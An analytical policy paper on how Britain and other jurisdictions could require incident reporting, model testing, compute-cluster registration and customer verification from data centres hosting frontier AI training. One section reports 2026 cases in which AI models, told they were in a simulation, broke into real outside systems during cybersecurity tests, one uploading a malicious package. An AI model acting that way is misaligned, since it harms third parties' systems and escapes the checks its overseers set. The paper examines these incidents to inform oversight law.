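Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data centres based on who their customers are. It applies to commercial storage or processing providers that knowingly serve government, or that handle important data for another critical-infrastructure business. A campus that trained models for one private developer could fall outside the Act, but would be covered if it hosted systems for a bank or a health department.

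A covered operator must keep a written programme to identify hazards that pose a material risk to the site and reduce them as far as reasonably practicable. It must also submit an annual report approved by its board. An AI model that could attack the site's control network is plausibly such a hazard. Since amendments in 2024, the government can order an operator to fix a seriously deficient risk management programme. The operator must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the site's availability, and otherwise within 72 hours.

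The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive, NIS2, covers companies that provide data-centre services to others, but not a company's in-house data centre. A frontier developer that built a campus in France purely for its own use would avoid the data-centre rules, though it might be covered for another reason. Covered companies must take security measures that extend to their suppliers. They must also give an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Member states must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important companies.

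Singapore's 2024 amendments to its Cybersecurity Act created a category for major providers of cloud and data-centre services, who must follow security codes and report certain incidents. The licence in the Digital Infrastructure Bill overlaps with this category. If an essential service runs on computers owned by someone else, the amendments also require the service provider to obtain legally binding security commitments from the owner. This is a useful precedent for AI conditions, as the British government could similarly require the cloud subsidiary to obtain commitments from its tenant.

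Canada's Bill C-8, as introduced in June 2025, does not cover data centres. Its list of vital services covers telecoms, banking, payment clearing, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. The federal cabinet could extend the list, but only to services that Parliament has authority to regulate, and an ordinary data centre may well be a provincial matter. A bank covered by the bill would have to manage risks from its suppliers, so its contract with a Canadian data centre might pass on some of those duties.

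### What counts as an incident?

Each law first defines an incident and then limits the duty to report by asking how much the incident matters.

| Law | What must happen | What it must affect | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2018 regulations | An event with an "actual adverse effect" | The security of network and information systems | Not covered |
| UK Bill | An event having, or "capable of having", an adverse effect | The operation or security of those systems | Covered |
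| NIS2 | An event "compromising" availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality | Data, or services reached through a network | Defined separately, with voluntary reporting |
| Australia | "Unauthorised" access, modification or impairment | Computers, data, programs or communications | Reportable if an impact on the site is likely |
| Singapore | An act "without lawful authority" that harms or jeopardises cybersecurity | The computer used, or another computer | Covered if the act jeopardises security |
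| Canada's Bill C-8 | Something that "interferes or may interfere" | A vital service or the operator's critical systems | Covered |

The British and European definitions of an incident are based on an event, which can be an accident. The Australian and Singaporean definitions require someone to have acted without authority, so a broken chiller is not a cyber incident in either country. Singapore needed the Digital Infrastructure Bill partly because of such failures.

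Of the definitions in the table, only Singapore's expressly mentions harm to *another* computer. Britain's refers to "network and information systems" without specifying whose. But the British duty to report depends on whether the incident had a significant impact, and under the Bill that is determined largely by the effect on the systems and continuity of the operator's own service.

The Bill's definition of a data-centre incident also includes one that "could have had" a significant impact. According to UK Parliament records, Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, wanted to delete those words and to replace "capable of having" with "likely to have" in the general definition. The Lords have since amended the Bill, so the final wording may differ.

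### Four events on the campus

#### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Stealing them breaches confidentiality, which counts under all of these definitions. In Britain, it is harder to say whose service the theft affects. The subsidiary would probably have to report the theft if the thief broke into the data hall or the cloud company's management software. It might not have to if the thief used a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, because the building and its network would have worked as intended.

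A government amendment in the Lords would make a cloud provider consider whether any data relating to its service had been compromised, not just data relating to users. A tenant's model stored on the service fits that wording fairly well. EU rules treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident only when the secrets belong to the company that must report. A landlord would need another ground for reporting the theft of a tenant's secrets, such as considerable damage to the tenant.

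#### An outage

A cooling failure that shuts down the whole campus for six hours is the clearest case for reporting in the UK and the EU, where a data-centre provider must report if its service becomes completely unavailable. Australia's cyber rules would apply only if an unauthorised act caused the failure. Of the four events, an outage is the least informative about AI safety, unless a model caused it.

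#### A model that enters outside systems during a test

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout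 by Google's AI* (2026).

If one of these tests had run on the English campus, the break-in would probably have been an "incident" under the Bill's literal wording, since it harmed the security of somebody's systems. It is much more doubtful that the cloud subsidiary would have had to report it, because the power stayed on, the cooling worked, and the traffic leaving the campus may have looked like any other customer's.

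Ofcom's best answer would rely on the words "could have had". If the same misconfiguration would have let the model into the campus's own control network, the operator arguably had a reportable near miss, even though the model attacked someone else. This argument fails if the tenant's machines had no path to the control network.

Singapore's definition fits the break-in better, because someone used one computer to harm another. But the 2024 duty on major data-centre providers applies only when an incident disrupts their service or significantly affects their business in Singapore. In each country, a victim covered by the law might also have to report the break-in, but could easily do so without knowing that an AI model was responsible.

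#### A dangerous capability found in evaluation

Suppose the developer finds, in a properly isolated test, that an unreleased model can attack power-station software without human help. This finding would not be an incident under the Bill, because the phrase "capable of having" describes an event, and the event here is the test, which threatened no system. A government lawyer might argue that the phrase covers the model's own capability, since the model can plainly harm network security, but that reading would also make every software flaw an incident as soon as a researcher discovered it.

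The other definitions do not cover this event either, because nobody has compromised any data, acted without authority or interfered with a service. If the capability were helping someone make a pathogen, it would not concern computer security at all. A government needs AI-specific reporting duties, like those in the EU and the American states, to cover this event.

| Event | UK Bill | NIS2 | Australia | Singapore's 2024 amendments |
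|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Probably, if the host's own systems or service were breached | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, if the Act covers the site | Only if it disrupts service or seriously affects the provider's business |
| Accidental outage | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant | No | No |
| Model enters outside systems | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not | Meets the definition, but probably not the reporting test |
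| Dangerous capability | No | No | No | No |

*The table shows whether the company hosting the model would have to report, not the victim.*

### Who must report, and would they know?

The cloud subsidiary would know about an outage immediately. It might notice a theft if somebody moved an unusually large amount of data or got in through the subsidiary's own systems. It would be unlikely to learn about the other two events, because a responsible cloud provider does not read its tenant's files or test results. It also has little reason to look, since the British deadlines start when it becomes aware of the incident.

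The frontier developer is best placed to know about all of them except a failure of the building, but it is only a customer on the campus. The Bill could apply to the developer in two ways. One is to treat its model as a regulated digital service. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet might be providing a cloud service, depending on how broadly a court reads the definition. Kidron and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment adding "an AI product or service" to the list, to find out whether the Bill already covered generative AI.

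The second way is the critical-supplier route in the government's October amendment, which Smith thinks would apply if an energy company or a data centre used the developer's model. But renting space on the campus makes the developer a customer of the cloud subsidiary, and it would become a supplier only if the subsidiary used one of its models, for instance to manage cooling. The route is more likely to apply because a bank or an electricity network relies on the model, in which case it would apply equally if the developer had no computers in Britain.

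Ministers had cases like the test break-ins in mind. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The amendment followed a week later. Its stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer had proposed a narrower change, which would have made new kinds of failure involving machine learning a factor in whether a company must report, even if the company had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

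A reporting deadline also does little to stop a fast-moving AI agent, because a duty to send a warning within 24 hours helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU needs a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time.

### Could a minister order testing?

The Bill gives ministers a separate power to issue national security directions to regulated companies. As introduced, it sets fines for non-compliance of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover. A minister might direct the cloud subsidiary to keep new frontier models off the campus until the AI Security Institute had tested them, and the tenant would then have to cooperate or train elsewhere.

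The minister would argue that a model able to break into networks unaided is a cyber threat in the ordinary meaning of the words, and that this one runs on a regulated company's equipment. The danger would be hard to call speculative after the 2026 incidents. Courts would probably defer to the minister on how serious it was, as the High Court did when it upheld the order to sell Upp.

Ministers designed the power to deal with compromises, or threatened compromises, of the systems that the Bill protects. The company would argue that a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen does not threaten those systems. It would also quote one of the government's amendments, which describes the directions as suited to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A standing order to test every future model looks like a general rule, which Parliament normally makes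 by legislation.

Under that wording, a minister could probably order tests of a named model after it had escaped its test environment, at least to find out whether it could attack the campus or its other tenants. Ordering routine tests before every release would probably be unlawful.

*Alex Sobel's amendment*, considered by MPs in the UK Parliament, would have gone further by allowing regulations that gave ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. A developer could cite it as a sign that ordinary directions do not go that far, though backbenchers often table amendments just to make a minister explain the existing text. The amendment covered emergency shutdowns but did not provide for routine testing.

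The October amendment is a better basis for testing. Smith reads it as backing the testing requirement with inspections, government-run tests and penalties for refusal. If the final Act says that, the argument about purpose would largely no longer apply to cyber risks. Smith objects that the clause was introduced too late for proper scrutiny and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Compulsory testing could add to those delays if the institute were short of staff.

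Ministers may also gain influence over developers through the developers' customers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government proposed a power to stop essential services from buying from risky vendors. A developer that refused testing might fear losing every British bank and power company as a customer, which would matter more to it than one campus. The minister would still need evidence that the vendor was a security risk, and refusing to join a voluntary scheme would be weak evidence by itself.

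Australian ministers have an older power, but its wording suits AI testing less well. Under section 32 of the Act, a minister can direct an operator to act if there is a risk of something "prejudicial to security". The Act takes its definition of *security* from intelligence law, where it covers espionage, sabotage, political violence, foreign interference and similar threats. That definition easily covers a foreign agency stealing a model, but probably not a model breaking into a company because its developer misconfigured a test, since no spy or saboteur was involved. The minister also needs an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency, must first negotiate in good faith, and can act only if no other regulatory system would deal with the risk.

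Australian officials can already require vulnerability assessments of the most important infrastructure systems, and EU authorities can order security audits and scans. These powers would let a government check whether an intruder could steal a model from a data centre, but they do not cover assessing what harm the model could do to others.

Britain could go further without another Act. The law firm BCLP says the Bill gives the Secretary of State wide powers, including powers to make regulations, issue codes of practice and give directions. Ministers could use regulations to require a report whenever a model on a regulated site breaks into someone else's systems, and could make the operator obtain the information from its tenant, as Singapore does with the owners of essential computers. Such regulations would have to serve the security of the networks that essential services depend on. That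 purpose closely fits break-ins by AI agents but mostly excludes cases where a model helps someone make a weapon.

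## Can operators of large computing clusters be made to report them and verify customers?

The cloud subsidiary at the English campus knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, though it may never learn that a tenant's model has broken into someone else's systems. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, so these billing records are enough to identify the few customers who could be doing it. A state can collect this information by requiring operators to report large computing clusters, which are groups of chips joined by fast networks so that they can work on one task. It can also require operators to verify who their customers are.

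Banks must verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and researchers have proposed similar rules for AI computing providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change as the technology advanced, so that the scheme covered frontier developers but not most other customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) set out four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. The English subsidiary already secures its site and keeps billing records. Verification would be harder, because the subsidiary would have to find out what the tenant uses the chips for, and enforcement could mean cutting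 off its largest customer.

A host state would need a statute written to require reporting and customer verification. A planning or energy authority that demanded a list of AI customers would again face the objection that it was using its powers for an improper purpose, and the subsidiary may have promised those customers confidentiality. A statute can override that promise and cover existing data centres as well as new ones.

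### How large is a large cluster?

Most American proposals have set the threshold at a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. To see whether a cluster qualifies, its owner multiplies the number of chips by the maximum speed of each. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, carries out about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a standard format for training. It works faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a cluster's calculated speed depends heavily on which format is used.

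| Number format | Maximum operations per second, per chip | Chips in a 10^20 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | About 44,000 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | About 22,000 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | About 11,000 |

The US Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule did not say which number format to use when measuring a cluster's performance. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format, but the draft also referred to performance "for AI training", which developers have mostly done in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. A host state that copied the threshold should name a format, because otherwise the owner of 20,000 chips would not know whether to report.

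At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, a 44,000-chip cluster draws roughly 90 MW. The 500 MW English campus could hold about 250,000 of these chips, more than five times the threshold.

The American proposals also use a threshold of 10^26 operations for a whole training run. A run's length is its total number of operations divided by the cluster's effective speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they reach 40% of their maximum:

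10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The full English campus could finish the same run in about five days. A cluster a quarter of the threshold size would need nearly four months, which a patient developer might accept. A duty to report clusters will therefore miss some frontier training unless the law also covers training runs.

### The 2023 order and the two draft rules

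On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. Commerce also had to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models about their training plans, protection of model weights and adversarial test results.

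In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting system. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the department every quarter if it planned to acquire a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second or start a training run of 10^26 operations within the next six months. Commerce would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them confidentially. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop.

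The proposal's required questions concerned models, weights and test results, so an owner that only rented out its cluster could have answered few of them. The proposal did not specifically require cluster owners to name their customers, although Commerce could have asked for the names.

The rule would also have missed part of the English campus, because it covered only American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. The frontier developer would have had to report a large training run in England, but the cloud subsidiary, a separate English company, probably would not have had to report the cluster. A host state therefore could not have relied on the US government to count the clusters on its territory.

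A separate Commerce proposal of 29 January 2024 would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, and would have let the department restrict customers from certain countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign persons that could lead to the training of a large model usable for malicious cyber activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). The tenant of the English campus is American, so its landlord would not have had to verify it as a foreign customer, whereas a British law would need to cover American customers above all.

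The legal basis for the cluster rule was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information about the industries that support national defence. Commerce therefore had to explain why the military needed information about safety tests of commercial AI models. It argued that defence suppliers would build these models into their products, where an unreliable model could kill people, and that the government had to prepare for enemies using such models. A company might have replied that Congress never meant a Korean War procurement law to be used to supervise AI developers.

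President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised either rule, so no court had to decide the question. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the customer rule as a proposal in March 2025. That rule also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so Commerce may be able to revive customer verification without a new Act.

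### California's clause for cluster operators

California's legislature passed a broader customer duty in 2024 as part of *SB 1047*, a bill on frontier AI safety. The bill required operators to assess whether a customer intended to train a model it covered whenever the customer, foreign or American, wanted enough computing power to do so.

The operator also had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, it had to keep these records, along with the internet addresses the customer used, for at least seven years. Operators also had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

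Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Exactly a year later California enacted SB 53, which has no clause for cluster operators. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists duties only for large frontier developers and the state itself.

### What Congress has taken up since

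The most complete American version of such rules is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December. It would have required data centres above 10^20 operations per second to report to a new AI safety office. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owners. Developers would have had to evaluate frontier models before release, and the office could have prohibited a release after a review of up to 90 days. The bill lapsed two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended.

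The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, focuses on AI developers rather than cluster operators. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to register, publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, and all frontier developers would have to report incidents. The summary mentions no duty for cloud providers, so the government would have no independent way to notice a developer that failed to register. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several of these areas, but states might still be free to regulate cluster operators. It remains before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

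Congress has shown more interest in Chinese customers. Commerce does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company can rent American chips it is barred from buying. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for such access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not acted on the bill by June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. A provider would need to know who a customer is to tell whether they need a licence, so the Act would indirectly require some customer verification. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

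Other members of Congress want data centres to disclose more for the sake of people who live nearby. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose who owns a site and how much power and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year. Both bills would help a government find large sites, but neither is designed to show who trains models there.

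*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that Congress was not expecting a vote on AI regulation soon. Any of the 2026 bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Law outside the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the compute used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, but the operator of the data centre that hosted the training does not have to confirm the figure. Separate energy rules require operators of data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use, but these reports do not identify customers.

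The Commission consulted on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in 2025. It wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, speed up permits for efficient sites and set common rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. None of those aims requires a provider to identify customers who train large models.

Neither the UK nor Canada appears to have a general duty to report AI clusters or verify computing customers. The data-centre duties in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concern the security of operators' own systems. Norway's register comes closer because it covers the kinds of service a data centre provides, but it does not cover tenants' training runs.

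South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to assess and reduce the risks of models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. A cloud provider that only rents out the chips does not have to report who used them.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country. A company must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that it knows or suspects someone will misuse. The permit rule is meant to stop smuggling and applies when chips leave the country. If a company in Johor installs 50,000 chips and rents them to a foreign developer over the internet, no chips cross the border, so the government learns nothing about the developer from the permit rule.

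### Privacy, split workloads and cost

Customer verification makes private companies collect personal information for the government. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, raised this concern about SB 1047. The concern is stronger for Commerce's customer rule, which covered foreign customers of any size. A provider would have had to check its American customers too, to find out which customers were foreign.

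A high threshold would remove most of the difficulty of verifying customers, because anyone who rents 20,000 chips is almost certainly a company and has already given the provider its name and bank details. BSA, a software trade group, suggested requiring AI reports only for foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations. This would also help address a complaint by i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, that the draft had no coherent scope and gave too little guidance on what a compliant programme would look like.

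However, a high threshold is easier to evade, because a developer could divide a training run among several providers and stay below the reporting level at each. Splitting a run slows it down, since the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between sites are slower than links within a building, but engineers are getting better at splitting runs. The government's best response is to collect reports centrally and add up each customer's use across providers. The government would also need to know which companies belong to the same group, which is why the Romney bill called for disclosure of the ultimate owners.

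The government could set a lower reporting threshold for customers than for clusters. If providers had to report any customer that used 10^25 operations in a quarter, a developer would need more than ten providers to complete a 10^26-operation training run in a quarter without being reported. But about 1,400 B200 chips running at 40% of their maximum would reach that threshold, so the rule would cover many customers who are not training frontier models, including companies that only run trained models.

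Reporting clusters takes little work. Commerce estimated that its September 2024 rule would apply to no more than 15 companies and take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Verifying customers takes more work because someone has to check that their documents are genuine. Doing this for a handful of very large customers costs a trivial amount compared with the chips, but it would be a real burden for a small provider that had to check every customer.

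Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all. Such thresholds do become outdated. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, so a fixed threshold covers more clusters every year. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim's moving threshold solves both problems only if officials can both raise and lower it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let them raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

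### What a host state could enact alone

Parliament could pass a law on large computing clusters without waiting for other countries. The cloud subsidiary is an English company with billions of pounds of equipment on English land, so a British regulator could easily enforce duties against it. The Act could make it register the cluster, name every customer above a threshold and keep records of their use. The subsidiary could calculate the most training a customer could have done from the number of chips rented and the hours they were used, without inspecting any models.

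The register should be confidential, as Commerce's would have been, since a public list of large clusters and their tenants would help spies and saboteurs choose targets. It would cover only activity in Britain. If the tenant trained a model in Texas, the subsidiary would see nothing until the tenant began running it in England, and even then it would see only that the customer was using a lot of computing power, not which model it was running. Governments would have to share their records to detect a training run divided between countries. Egan and Heim call for international cooperation for this reason, as do Heim and colleagues.

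In Canada, a province could probably regulate clusters on its own territory. The federal Parliament would need a constitutional basis, and its power over criminal law is a plausible one. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal controls on toxic substances as criminal law because they used prohibitions and penalties to protect the public from a recognised danger. A federal cluster law could use prohibitions and penalties in the same way.

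A legislature writing such an Act could put safety duties directly on developers, as the EU does. A duty on cluster operators would still help find developers that have not come forward. It could also cover a company that trains models in the host country but sells them only elsewhere, which the EU's Act does not.

Of the three conditions, the reporting condition is the easiest to include. The Act could require any developer on the register to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the government could use the register to identify who owes that duty. The subsidiary would report only incidents it can detect, such as a theft through its own systems or a customer using far more computing power than declared.

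A *testing condition* could bar the subsidiary from running a new frontier model until the AI Security Institute certified that it had evaluated the model. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has a similar design, which makes federal access to frontier models compulsory but gives the government no power to block a release. The subsidiary cannot easily tell when its tenant has loaded a new model, so it would depend on the tenant to declare it. The duty to submit to testing should therefore bind the tenant too.

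The subsidiary could help least with the *safety-standard condition*. It can check that a tenant has published a safety framework, but the Act would have to leave checking compliance to a regulator or an independent auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would.

A cluster law could also give the state a more precise sanction than cutting off the electricity. If the law copied SB 1047's shutdown requirement, a regulator could order the subsidiary to suspend one tenant's chips without interrupting computing for the banks and hospitals on the same campus. The tenant could take its model to another country, but would have to find computing power there to run it.

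## What conditions can come with subsidies and incentive contracts?

A government that is already offering a company money or other help can make AI safety one of the terms now, whereas a cluster law, which would bind every large operator, has to pass Parliament first. Because the company agrees to the subsidy terms, they can go further than conditions the government imposes, for example by covering every model the developer trains in Texas. But they bind only companies that want the help, and the developer that most needs supervision may turn it down.

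A company that ignores a regulation often commits an offence, whereas one that breaks a subsidy contract usually only loses future payments or has to repay money.

### AI Growth Zones

The British government has chosen five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 MW. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) offers data centres there cheaper electricity from April 2027, with a review in 2030. For a 500 MW site, the discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Ontario, by contrast, wants data centres to pay the full cost of their power, as Kervin (2026) reports in *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres*.

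The department put the largest saving at £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, that implies consumption of about 3.3 million megawatt-hours, so the English campus would save about £47 million a year if it were in the North East. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres* (2026), a party statement opposing the discount, puts the annual electricity bill of such a site at about £900 million. The North East discount would therefore cut the bill by roughly 5%. The discount was still a proposal in early December 2026.

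Projects in the zones also get priority for grid capacity, engineering support to speed up their connections, and help with planning. The department thinks the package could get power to a site up to five years sooner. Two public lenders, the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, may share the cost of some projects.

In return for support, the UK government mostly wants proof that a site is viable. Its guidance for applicants, *AI Growth Zones* (2025), requires at least 500 MW of power by 2030, 100 acres of land by 2028, enough water, and planning permission or a credible plan to get it. Officials also look favourably on jobs, training and low-carbon energy. The guidance contains no condition on AI safety, model testing or incident reporting. The applicants are councils, data-centre developers and energy firms, which could not promise much about a frontier model unless they had already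 found a tenant and obtained its agreement.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government went further with the Data Centre Covenant, published alongside the Budget on 28 October 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Data Centre Covenant* that the government described it as "a clear offer" of faster delivery in return for responsible development. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) contains five tests. All data centres are "encouraged" to meet them, but "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for extra help.

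| Test | What data centres should do | Further expectations of strategic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cover the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request | None stated |
| Local communities | Meet existing planning requirements | Agree a Local Benefit Plan with substantial investment, linked to the size of the development |
| Environment | Design new sites for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, save water and reuse heat where practical | Report every year on energy, water, emissions and heat reuse |
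| Jobs and industry | Create lasting jobs, fund apprenticeships and prioritise UK suppliers | For the most important sites, help develop and deploy British AI hardware |
| Security | Give public services secure access to computing power, work with national technical authorities, share relevant information and join government exercises | None stated |

The security test is the closest to AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) says the authorities include the National Cyber Security Centre and the exercises cover how to prioritise essential services. Its summary of the test mentions no duty to submit models for testing or to report AI incidents. The Treasury names the AI Security Institute in the introduction, but only as one of Britain's strengths.

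Officials could argue that "relevant information" includes the theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. But the legal test applies to data centres, and the tenant would hold most of the evidence.

The covenant is voluntary, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test. The Treasury published it as a policy paper rather than a contract for companies to sign, and Bot Mutiny's account names no signatories. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, whose main concern is the climate, called it "completely lacking in teeth" in an interview (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*).

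Projects that qualify get help with their power supply. A group of ministers chaired by the AI minister will reserve grid capacity for strategic sites, reallocate capacity that other projects give up, and help transfer existing connection contracts to these sites. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may also generate their own power on site while they wait for a connection.

The government has not yet defined "strategic" and has promised to publish additional criteria for strategic projects. Ministers could therefore add a testing or reporting criterion without rewriting the five tests. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* suggests that the covenant may complicate investment decisions until companies know the conditions, which gives ministers a reason to decide soon.

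### Legal limits on the terms

A company's agreement does not free the government from the rule against improper purpose, and subsidies also have rules of their own.

In the UK, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 covers financial assistance that a public authority gives to particular businesses, if it could affect competition, trade or investment. The electricity discount probably counts, although this is arguable because ministers plan to fund it by exempting data centres from some electricity-system costs. Moving a project up the grid queue probably does not count, because it involves no transfer of public money.

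Before giving a subsidy, an authority must be satisfied that it is consistent with seven principles. In summary, the subsidy must:

- pursue a specific policy objective that corrects a market failure or an unfairness;
- be proportionate to that objective and limited to what is necessary;
- change what the recipient does;
- not normally pay for what the recipient would have funded anyway;
- be an appropriate tool, where less distorting ones would not work;
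- keep harm to competition and investment within the UK to a minimum;
- do more good than harm overall.

A term requiring independent testing of unreleased models could help a subsidy satisfy these principles. If the cloud company would have built the campus anyway, paying it to build is hard to justify, but the testing would be a change in behaviour. The government would have to state safer AI as one of the subsidy's objectives from the start. It would also have to explain why it needed to spend £47 million a year on something the developer might do for much less.

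The covenant's preference for UK suppliers, in the fourth test, is riskier than a safety term. The Act bans subsidies that depend on using British goods or services instead of imported ones, so ministers could not safely make the electricity discount conditional on that preference.

A rival data-centre company could challenge the subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, normally within a month of its publication. The tribunal applies judicial review principles and can order the recipient to repay. The cloud subsidiary would then lose the money because of the government's mistake, so its lenders would want to see the legal analysis before relying on the discount.

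Ministers must also respect the purpose of the fund. In 1994 the High Court held that the government had unlawfully agreed to spend aid money on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980 allowed spending to promote development, and officials had advised that the dam was a bad investment. The National Wealth Fund's statute, passed when the fund was called the UK Infrastructure Bank, gives it the objectives of tackling climate change and supporting regional and local growth. A loan that served regional growth could probably carry a reporting duty as a secondary term. If the fund rejected an excellent project only because the tenant refused testing, the applicant could argue that the fund had abandoned its statutory objectives.

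Equal treatment is a weaker constraint in England. In a 2018 case about refunds of competition fines to tobacco companies, the Supreme Court held that equal treatment is part of the ordinary requirement of rationality, rather than a separate ground of review. Ministers could therefore ask more of frontier developers than of ordinary cloud customers, since the risks differ, but they would struggle to justify requiring tests from one frontier developer and excusing a similar one.

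EU law generally bans state aid that distorts competition and trade between member states. A government must normally get the European Commission's approval before paying aid, unless an exemption applies. It must recover unlawful aid with interest. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024.

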